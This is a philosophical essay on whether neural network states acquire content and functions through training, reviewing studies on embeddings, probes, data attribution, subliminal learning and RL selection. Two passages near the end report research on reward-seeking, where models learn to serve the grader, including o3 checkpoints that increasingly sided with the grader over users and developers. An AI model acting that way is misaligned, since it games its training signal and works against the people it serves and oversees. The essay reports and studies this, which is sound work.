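Two words can have close vectors because of how each occurs with many other words, rather than how often the two occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order in word-embedding models and in large language models. The circle remained after the researchers removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from their Wikipedia counts. Words such as "ski" and "beach"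 are also associated with particular times of year, and a modest number of such words is enough to put the months in order. Number words, which have no season, don't have this effect. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) finds that word analogies are similarly robust, and explains them by attributes that many words share. January's vector is therefore close to February's because the seasons affect what people write, which creates a pattern across a large part of the vocabulary.

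Language models have more parts than word2vec, but their first steps are nearly as simple. Before training, a model with a vocabulary of V words gives each of them a probability of about 1/V. Consider the weight that links the current word i to the next word j. The input is 1 when the current word is i and 0 otherwise, so the average of target minus output, times input, is

P(i)P(j | i) − P(i)/V

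Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that early in training, the output weights of a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reflect how often one word follows another. The weight linking word i to word j stays close to the learning rate times the number of steps times the difference between how often j follows i and how often it would if every word were equally likely to come next. The weights that select which earlier words to draw on grow much more slowly at first, roughly with the fourth power of the number of steps.

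To test the theory, they trained a three-layer model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. After 30 passes through the stories, the predicted and actual weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction). After 100 passes, the similarity remained above 0.7, and the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for giving every word equal probability, to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, a full language model, the match was strong early in training and then weakened. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) describes a related progression in the vectors for individual tokens when the starting weights are small. These vectors first reflect which answers go with a token, and only later how that depends on the surrounding tokens. In an addition task, the vectors for numbers first formed a line in order of size and later split into odd and even. Simple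 counts therefore explain the early weights well, but the later weights depend on correlations among many words at once.

### Training compared with recruitment

When a cow walks up to the gate, the cow triggers the opening, and the training that set the weights is the structuring cause. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a practical reason to look to training for explanations. An engineer can train an image classifier with fewer than 100 lines of code that people understand. The finished network has millions of weights, and at the time of writing they knew of nobody who could say how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They think that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which no short description can capture. Their argument supports treating training as the structuring cause of a network's behaviour.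 Dretske's recruitment also requires that a state gained control of an output because of what the state indicated, and gradient descent differs from his examples in ways that bear on this requirement.

A rat learns from what happens after it presses the lever, but the gate's error comes from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "external set of examples". These examples supply the right answers whatever the network does, so the farmer can train the gate on stored pictures with the motor unplugged. This doesn't count against calling training a structuring cause, because whoever wired the thermostat to the heater didn't wait for the thermostat to act and see what happened either. But it means that the correlations that structure the network are correlations with the farmer's labels.

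Gradient descent also adjusts all the weights at once, whereas Dretske's formula concerns one state C and one condition F. The shape detector indicated the right answer on 90% of the pictures throughout training, but whether it kept any control depended on the brightness detector. Something similar happens in animals. Rats that have learned that a noise predicts a shock learn little about a light that later accompanies the noise, which psychologists call blocking. In both cases, what a state indicates explains its control only when compared with what the other available states indicate.

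That comparison can still support a causal claim. If the detectors had swapped their rates of agreement, their final weights would have swapped too. Sometimes, as in the gate, the final weights depend on the starting weights as well as the correlations. If both detectors agreed with the target on every picture, weights that started at zero would both end at 0.5, but weights that started at 0.4 and 0 would end at 0.7 and 0.3.

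The most serious difference for Dretske is that training builds the indicator. The rat's state C indicated the light before it had any influence on the paw. In the untrained gate, h was 0.2 for a cow and 0.3 for a horse, so it was, if anything, a sign of horses. It also had some control over the output already, because v started at 0.5. Partly because of that control, training raised w₁, which made h respond more to cows. Training also raised v, because h was positive when the output needed to be higher. The equations for a and b have the same form, with the weight into the hidden layer and the weight out of it each driving the other's growth. It is therefore equally true that h came to indicate cows because it controlled the gate and that it came to control the gate because it indicated cows.

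A defender of Dretske could apply the formula to a later stretch of training. Once h is higher for cows than for horses, v keeps rising because of that difference, which looks like recruitment. The defender could instead apply the formula to the input x₁, which was correlated with cows before training started. In that case, though, training recruited the signal for a horn-shaped outline, and h only carries that signal to the motor. On either reading, correlations in the training examples help explain why the gate now opens for cows. It is harder to show that what h itself indicated explains this, because h was still becoming an indicator for much of the training.

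## Experiments that vary or follow the training history

The farmer's gate has three weights, so anyone can work through its training by hand. In a network with millions of weights, researchers need experiments to find out which correlations produced a given state. They can save copies of the network during training and watch the state develop. They can also change the training data, retrain the network and see whether the state still forms. Many things change together as a network trains, so retraining gives better evidence about causes than watching does. But retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers tend to do it with small models or for short stretches of training.

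### Program states that the text never shows

Karel is a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on 500,000 random Karel programs. Each program came after five pairs of grids, which showed the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never included the robot's position between commands. By the end of training, given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

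Keeping track of the robot would presumably help with this task. At intervals of about 5% of training, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations while it wrote programs, and trained probes to read off the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes' scores meant little early on. At one point the model answered every problem with nine "pick marker" commands, which left a probe with almost nothing to learn. Over the second half of training, though, the scores rose with the model's success at writing programs. For the simplest probes, a linear fit to the scores accounted for 90% of the variation in the model's success.

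The probes might have worked out the robot's position themselves, since a powerful probe could learn to do this even if the activations held only a list of the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command got a new meaning, so "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should be as accurate as the original ones.

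| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the activations seem to hold more than a list. The gap was smallest, at 1.7 points, for the most powerful probe with left and right swapped. That makes sense, because the swap mostly reflects the robot's path, and a powerful probe can learn to reflect it back. There is weaker evidence that the model also represents commands it hasn't written yet. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

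This control changes the probes' task but doesn't change the model or its training. It shows that information about the robot develops during training, at about the time the model learns to write correct programs. It doesn't show whether the model uses this information to choose its commands, or which features of the training text produced the information.

### How often a fact comes up

Language models learn facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For some relations of this kind, one formula turns the model's activations for the subject into its activations for the answer. If s is the vector for "Miles Davis" partway through the model, and o is the vector from which the model produces "trumpet", then

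o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a vector, and both are the same for every musician. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations have such a linear representation and others don't. They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, then used the formula to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. Their main measure of how linear a relation was was the share of edits that worked.

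They also counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text, which was about two trillion tokens for two of their three models. Editing success had a correlation of 0.82 with this count, 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the answer's. On average, more than 90% of edits worked once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for a model with seven billion weights, 2,000 times for one with six billion, and 4,000 times for one with a billion. In the two models they followed through training, it didn't matter how early the pairs reached the threshold.

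A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. The seven-billion-weight model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Whether a fact is represented linearly seems to affect what a model can do with it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that support new inferences after further training from facts that a model can only recall. Linearity was a better predictor than recall of which facts would support inferences, even after controls for recall, the size of the relation and the frequency of the subject.

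Merullo and colleagues didn't change how often anything occurred, and common facts probably differ from rare ones in other ways too. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) intervene on the training data. They pick facts that a model knows at some point in training, then find and edit the recent training documents in which the subject and the answer occur together. They then go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat that stretch of training with the edited documents. Their results supported a link between co-occurrence and the model's answers, but showed that co-occurrence was not the only cause. Other words may carry some of the same information, as Karkada and colleagues found with the months.

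### Building the correlation into the data

Nadkarni and colleagues measured answers rather than internal states. Researchers who train a network on invented data can set a correlation exactly and then examine the network's internal states. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* to explain why many language models have a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones. They suspected that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. In a set of news articles, two reports of events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

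Their artificial examples each made two statements, along the lines of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British". With probability ρ both statements were true, and otherwise both had random endings. A model that works out whether the first statement is true can predict the end of the second one better. If there are many possible endings, this reduces the average loss on the second ending by

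H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and nothing when ρ is 1. Small transformers trained on these examples first memorised the facts. Over a longer period they then developed a direction that separated true from false, and their loss fell.

In the simplest version of the model, the direction also formed when ρ was 1. Every training statement was then true, so a state that distinguished true from false could not have reduced the loss. The facts that the model had memorised, together with a step that rescales its activations, were enough to produce the direction. The earlier results look like recruitment, in which a state forms because it helps to predict the next words, but this one shows that a state can separate two conditions without having formed for that reason. The result also depended on the design of the network.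 When the researchers let training set the weights that select earlier words, and again used only true statements, the model learned to ignore the first statement and could not handle false ones.

### Removing examples and training again

If a network gives a certain output, which of its training examples are responsible? One could remove an example and retrain, but this would take a separate training run for each example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the effect instead. Let uᵢ be the importance of example i, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if someone removes the example. Let f be the trained network's loss on a test question. Then

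f without example i ≈ f − ∂f/∂uᵢ

The derivative measures how f would respond to a tiny change in importance. Computing it requires working backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the losses that would result from removing a random 1% of the examples and retraining. Their predictions correlated with the true losses at 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for an earlier method, and at 0.97 for a language model with two billion weights. These predictions hold for one network with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, because retraining without fixing these would give a somewhat different network even on the same data.

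In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the method on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the rest was worked examples, single sums, instructions in words and short pieces of code. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying. Predictions over a full training run were barely better than chance, with correlations of about 0.2, but the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps.

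The researchers also copied the model when it had just begun to solve the test problems, then continued training the copy, leaving out one kind of text at a time. When they left out a random selection of text instead, the model went on to solve 148 of the 200 problems. It solved none without worked examples and 126 without single sums. Leaving out code or verbal instructions made little more difference than leaving out random text. The worked examples were therefore necessary for the skill in this setting. But they had the same format as the test problems, so without them the model may have lost its method of calculation, its ability to handle the format, or both.

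Lee and colleagues ranked individual blocks of text by their influence in different training runs. Between runs that differed in random seed, batch size or variant of gradient descent, the correlation between rankings never exceeded 0.09, although the differences between kinds of text did recur. The low correlations complicate Rupert's defence of Dretske, in which a state gets its content from the particular occasions that brought a reward, because how much a given occasion contributed in these models depended on incidental features of the run. A learning-history account would do better to appeal to what the useful occasions had in common.

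Unlike Lee and colleagues, who traced a skill, Chen, Luo and Pan (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) traced a part of the network. Attention heads are components of a transformer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" has just occurred again, an induction head makes "B" more probable. Chen and colleagues calculated which training samples most strengthened these heads in four small language models, then repeated the stretch of training in which the heads form. The heads formed late or stayed weaker when the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, were deleted, and formed sooner when those samples were duplicated. Deleting or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

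The influential samples were full of repetition. They included formatting code and a meaningless string of "Aczg" repeated over and over. Artificial repetitive text also strengthened the heads, by about 10 to 16% at the end of the stretch. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the heads' strength, although changing the data could also have affected that ability in other ways.

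This is good evidence that a regularity in the training data was a structuring cause of an internal component, because the heads came to exploit the regularity that the influential samples contained. But no small set of samples was essential. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the changes, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples. Repetition is so common in text that almost any large sample can produce them. The experiments explain why the heads are there but don't test whether they represent anything, so someone who doubts that networks have content can accept all of these results and call an induction head a copying device.

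### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can learn a trait from training data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. An experimenter tells one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The experimenter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers, and trains another copy, the student, on the rest. The student then often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

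Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with several animals, using 10,000 lists for each student. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In one setup, training on the numbers of a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 50.4% when the student was given the same opening instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them.

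*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identifies an internal state that explains much of the effect. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model produced the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers hardly acquired the preference.

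It is less clear when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights, and gave a theoretical reason. Under suitable conditions, a step of gradient descent that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small set of extra ones. Blank and colleagues thought that it also required a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's changes separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got it without any of these conditions, although it was much weaker between different models. This table gives their results for one family of small models:

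| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that preserved only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. The effect was then 40% to 92% as large as before in these models, but only 5% to 36% as large in another family. In some models, then, training on lists where certain numbers appear more often can pass on a liking for an animal.

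The owl case doesn't fit Dretske's account of recruitment, in which a state gains control because of what it indicates. The numbers carried information about the teacher, which helps explain why the student changed. The student's new state seems to be about owls, but nothing in its training on numbers depended on whether there was an owl anywhere. A defender of the account could say that the state got its content in pre-training, from human-written text about owls, and that the numbers only gave it more influence. That may be right, but then the examples that give a state control over an output need not show what the state is about.

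Even "a preference for owls" may be too strong a description. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies use teachers that favour the animal. They therefore can't show whether the student acquires the liking or only the concept, which might make any mention of owls more likely. Training a student with an owl-hating teacher might help settle this.

### One skull from two histories

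Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed each visitor 15 pictures at a time. The visitor picked one or more favourites, and the program made altered versions of them for the next round. A small neural network produced each picture by taking the coordinates of a point and giving the colour at that point. Nobody set a target, but visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a skull.

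Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rebuilt the skull network in regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took the same arrangement of units with new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colours. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because every unit has an activation at every point in the picture, they could draw each unit's activations as a picture and see how each network builds the skull.

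In the bred network, the left and right sides match from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the sides don't match until the last layer, and most units show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the gradient-trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues describe the gradient-trained network's organisation as fractured, because it stores the same information in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

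The order might lie in combinations of units rather than in single units, as in the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked at the main patterns across many units, and changed weights in random combinations. They still found the same contrast.

The networks' histories differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. The bred network started small and grew, and people chose among its ancestors without a fixed target. Gradient descent alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in organisation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that adding a term to the loss gives gradient-trained networks a more orderly organisation, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result when researchers specified the desired regularities in advance.

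Kumar and colleagues write that the bred network knows that its skull is symmetric, while the other does not. Their evidence is that the bred network uses the same weights to draw both sides. The networks' histories produced this difference in structure, but it doesn't follow that any unit is about symmetry or about a mouth. It is hard to say what would count as an error by the "mouth" unit. And since both networks draw the same skull, a difference in content between them could explain a difference in what they draw only after someone changed their weights, by hand or by further training.

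## Whether trained states have functions

It was hard to say what would count as an error by the "mouth" unit in the network bred to draw a skull. It is easier to say when a heart has failed. Hearts are supposed to pump blood, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. Many philosophers hope that finding out what a state is supposed to do will likewise explain how it can be wrong about the world.

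Teleological theories of mental content usually rely on the selected-effects theory, according to which a thing's function is whatever effect explains why selection favoured things of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's version for the parts of organisms. Roughly, a part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did to help the organism's ancestors reproduce, if natural selection favoured the underlying genes for that reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors reproduce, so only pumping is a function of hearts.

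A function of this kind can survive damage. A pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if an injury prevents it from secreting any, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. If its function were whatever it now tends to do, the injured gland would be working perfectly. Because a function can differ from what something now does, it could make h's response to the goat a mistake. "Supposed to" has no moral meaning here, since the standard is only a fact about history.

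Few defenders of the theory require functions to come from genetic evolution. Ruth Millikan extended it to ideas that people pass on to one another, David Papineau to learning, and Dretske to conditioning, as in the rat. Extending it to networks requires showing that gradient descent is also the right kind of process and that it gives functions to the network's internal states.

### One network or many variants

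Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, but the farmer had only one gate. When w₁ rose from 0.2 to 0.29, no gate with the lower weight died out, because the training program replaced one number with another. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the related difference that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter for functions, since both processes create a standard of normal and abnormal performance.

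A variation on the gate supports them. Suppose that the farmer doesn't calculate any slopes. Instead, the farmer nudges all three weights at random by a tiny amount, shows the gate the first cow again, and keeps the nudge only if the loss falls. Near the starting weights, the loss falls by about

0.9 × (change in w₁) + 0.36 × (change in v)

so the farmer keeps the nudges for which this sum is positive. If the nudges are equally likely in every direction, the ones that the farmer keeps raise w₁ on average two and a half times as much as v, and on average leave w₂ where it was. The first step of gradient descent had the same proportions, raising w₁ by 0.09 and v by 0.036. In 2021, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a general version of this result: averaged over many runs, evolving a network's weights by small random mutations is equivalent to gradient descent on the loss.

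It would be odd if two gates had the same weights but only one had functions, just because the farmer worked out each step differently. But whether a change was tried before it was kept matters more than whether it was random. With random nudges, the farmer tried a higher w₁ and kept it because it reduced the loss, whereas gradient descent raises w₁ because doing so *would* reduce the loss. Selected-effects functions depend on what things have actually done, so a single step of gradient descent doesn't seem to be enough to create one.

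Many training steps together may amount to selection. If the higher w₁ had made the outputs worse, later steps would have lowered it again, as they lowered the shape detector's weight after the thirteenth step. By the end of training, w₁ stays near 1 because the outputs are right at that value. This resembles maintenance selection in biology, which removes new harmful mutations and so preserves a trait that every member of a species already has.

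The gate still leaves no copies of itself. According to the encyclopedia, Justin Garson has argued that copying isn't necessary and that differential retention is enough, meaning that some things are retained over others because of what they do. On his view, selection among the connections in a brain could also confer functions. The gate's connections seem to meet this looser standard. Training removed the connection from the mane detector and kept the one from the horn detector because of their effects on the output, even though the mane connection started out stronger, at 0.3 against 0.2.

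It is less clear that h qualifies. Training gradually turned a poor horse detector into a good cow detector, rather than selecting h from a range of candidate cow detectors. A large network comes closer to Garson's account, because it starts with many hidden units with random weights, and those that happen to be useful gain influence sooner. Even there, training also builds much of what it keeps.

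### Selection among replies

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection. In a common version, a language model writes several replies to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat all possible replies as a population and derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait.

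Let s be the amount of some trait in a reply, such as politeness, and let T be the average of s over the replies that the model might write. Let ω be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. Then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term. It is positive if replies with more of the trait become more probable. The other term, transmission, accounts for changes in how much of the trait the same reply has after the step. For politeness it is zero, because a reply is equally polite whichever version of the model writes it.

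Suppose that of every 100 replies a model gives, 40 are correct and polite, 10 correct and rude, 20 wrong and polite, and 30 wrong and rude. The grader checks only correctness, and one training step makes each correct reply 20% more probable and each wrong one 20% less. The share of polite replies rises from 60% to 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 64%. The covariance between politeness and the factor by which a reply's probability is multiplied is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04, which accounts for the whole change. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads in this way, without being rewarded itself, a hitchhiker.

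In one experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice sums that came with a hint from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no such effect. The sum of the covariances over training came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

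Politeness in the example contributed nothing to the reward, so on the selected-effects theory it has no function, like the noise of the heart. Hint-following in the experiment may have spread because of what it did, since following a hint that is usually right is a way to get the answer right. The covariance can be positive in both cases. To attribute a function to a trait, one has to know what caused it to spread, and the Price equation doesn't include this. The equation follows from the definitions of T and ω alone, so it would hold even if an engineer typed in the new weights by hand.

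Even if training has the same mathematical form as natural selection, that doesn't establish that trained networks have functions, since processes that confer none can also have that form. Steven Frank (2025) used the Price equation to bring various optimisation and learning algorithms into one framework. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and reinforcement learning as feedback loops that both follow replicator-like equations, in which more successful options become more common. These comparisons do make it hard to argue that networks can't have functions because training has the wrong mathematical form.

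A framework that separates the causes of a trait's spread would be more useful here. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces one called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants and does it. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after sufficiently varied training. If a trait spreads because it brings reward in many environments, the case that it has a function is stronger than the case that politeness does.

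Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a model's internal activations while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that went with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and each feature's covariance with correctness predicted its change at each step with a correlation of 0.98. But the researchers had frozen the part of the network that computes these features, so the features became more active only because the model more often wrote replies in which they occur. Selection among replies can therefore change how often an internal state occurs without having produced the state.

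### Functions from learning with feedback

Perhaps functions don't depend on selection. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of something if the thing is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. This definition covers selection and learning, but it also covers effects that aren't functions. A leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas knocks out everyone who comes to repair it, but nobody thinks the hose has the function of knocking people out.

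Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replaces Wright's formula with three alternative conditions. An output is a *stabilised function* of a system if the system produces it now because producing it contributed to evolutionary success, to an organism's survival, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it again. Only the survival condition mentions organisms, so a machine could meet the learning condition. If someone learns to press a key because it earns money, pressing it becomes a stabilised function, even if the habit doesn't help them survive or have children.

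One of Shea's main examples of learning with feedback is close to gradient descent. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see 15 degrees to the left at first miss when they reach for a target, but they become accurate again over a series of attempts. Each miss has a size and a direction, and the system that controls reaching adjusts accordingly, as a network's weights do after an error. This description doesn't require the brain to try many variants and keep the best.

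The untrained gate never opened for the cow, which raises the question of how opening could have contributed to anything. Shea allows that getting close to an outcome can reinforce it, as can the bad consequences of doing the opposite. The gate's outputs for cows rose from 0.1 to 0.16 and kept rising, and the size of the error determined each change. So on Shea's account it doesn't matter much whether gradient descent selects among variants or adjusts one system.

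One complication is that the farmer may have trained the gate on stored pictures with the motor unplugged. In that case no cow came in during training, so the output that training stabilised was a number near 1, and letting in cows is at most something the farmer designed the gate to do. A model that learns by running code or moving a robot doesn't have this problem, because its outputs have consequences while it learns.

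Shea also requires robustness. He calls an outcome a *task function* if a system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of relevant conditions, and if learning, evolution, survival or deliberate design accounts for it. Responding to both 20°C and 19.5°C doesn't count as responding to different inputs, but responding to either warmth or light does. The gate responds only to a horn-shaped outline, so it probably fails this test. A large image classifier that recognises cows from the side, in shadow or behind a fence would probably pass. Robustness comes in degrees, so having a task function may be a matter of degree too.

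### Functions borrowed from engineers

Even if a trained network has functions, they might come from the intentions of the people who trained it, as with the metal strip in a thermostat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such functions can't explain where content first comes from, because they depend on what people already have in mind. Shea accepts design as a source of task functions, but for this reason sets design aside when explaining content that doesn't derive from anyone's thoughts.

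*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. The programmers' choice of target might explain why 550 is a credit score. Lucie also asks what 13,483 means, the first output of a neuron in the middle of the network, and the bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself. The bank may be right, but nobody there chose a meaning or a function for that neuron, so if it has a function, the function comes from training.

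Animal breeders also choose what to reward. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Suppose that some state in a tame fox's brain indicates that a friendly person is near, and that it spread because it made foxes tamer. It seems wrong to say that the state has its function only on loan from Belyaev, who knew nothing about it. One could object that foxes already had functions from their wild ancestors, whereas a network has nothing before training. That is a real difference between foxes and networks, but it doesn't explain why breeding could give a function to a new trait while training couldn't. (The foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. These were hitchhikers, so the fact that nobody chose a trait is no proof that it has a function.)

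The objection also confuses what the farmer intended with what the farmer's choices caused. Gradient descent follows the labels even when they are wrong. If a mistake with the file swapped them, training would produce a gate for horses, whatever the farmer wanted. The farmer's intention matters to training only as a cause of the labels. Similarly, Shea says that when people learn for money, we can explain how payment shaped a habit without explaining why money motivates them.

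Reward-seeking may be a case in which a network acquires a function against its makers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The researchers' explanation is that attending to the grader reliably earns a high score under almost any scoring rule. If they are right, a tendency that OpenAI didn't ask for grew because it led to high scores, and its function, if it has one, can't come from OpenAI's intentions.

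The borrowed-function objection is therefore strongest for outputs. We need the farmer's purposes to say that the gate is *for* letting in cows, but not to say that training kept the connection from the horn detector because of its effect on the loss.

### What bears the function

The functions discussed so far belong to a weight, a reply and the behaviour of a whole system, but the learning-history account needs functions for activations, because the activation h, not the weight w₁, is supposed to be about cows. This gap appears in Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that training gives functions to configurations of weights but hypothesise that a model's activations refer to things in the world.

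Millikan's idea of a derived function could connect the two. On her view, a new item can get a function from the mechanism that produces it. Shea gives the example of an infant who learns to recognise a particular person. If evolution gave the infant's learning mechanism the function of tracking people by their faces, the new state has the function of tracking that person. A more general mechanism doesn't yield anything so definite. The evolutionary function of classical conditioning is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. Gradient descent is at least as general, so what h could derive from it is little more than the function of helping to reduce the loss. The trained weights are a better source. If w₁ has the function of making h high when there are horns in the picture, then h has the derived function of being high on those occasions. (Whether that makes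 h about horns, cows or labels is a further problem.)

Shea's solution is to give functions only to the outputs of whole systems. An internal state then gets its content from a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that helps to explain how the system performs its task. So h needs no function of its own, but it must carry information that accounts for the system's success, and it is wrong when the condition it carries information about is absent. This seems to suit networks better than Garson's standard, which requires training to have kept h in preference to some rival. But it requires a way to determine which internal states a network has. Landau and Keren, who draw on Shea's theory, list this among the things researchers must supply before claiming to know what a large model represents.

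### When two activations are the same state

A learning history can bear on a present state only if the same state occurred earlier, and Litch objects that Dretske doesn't say what makes two states the same. Litch considers three possible replies and rejects them all.

Dretske could accept that learned contents are extremely specific, and say that contents always depend on an animal's particular history. But they would then depend on the animal's exact position and the lighting at the time, so psychology could hardly generalise about them. He could instead define C as any member of a set of exact patterns. But each pattern would still be rare, and Litch can't see how belonging to a set would make any causal difference. The remaining option, defining C as whatever indicates a cow, is circular. It also seems to exclude the state that occurs in response to a goat, which must be C if the animal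 is to mistake the goat for a cow.

Litch wants a description that mentions nothing outside the animal but still helps explain what the state causes. She remarks that a connectionist model (a neural network) can supply one. In a 2007 proposal of this kind, Shea suggested that the vehicles of content in some networks are clusters of points. Each point's coordinates are the activations of a hidden layer, so similar patterns lie close together. Other researchers use regions or directions in the same space.

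The rule for changing weights shows why closeness matters. Suppose that three hidden units feed one output. A cow on the left gives them the activations (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), a cow on the right gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and a horse gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). A training step on one pattern, p, changes the output for another pattern, q, by

η × error × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, a gradient step on the left-hand cow raises the output for the right-hand cow by 0.094 and the output for the horse by only 0.026. The network therefore learns about one view from the other, and neither pattern needs to occur twice. After learning, the patterns also pass through the same outgoing weights, so they have similar effects. This answers Litch's complaint about sets, because the similarity that unites the members makes a causal difference both during learning and after it.

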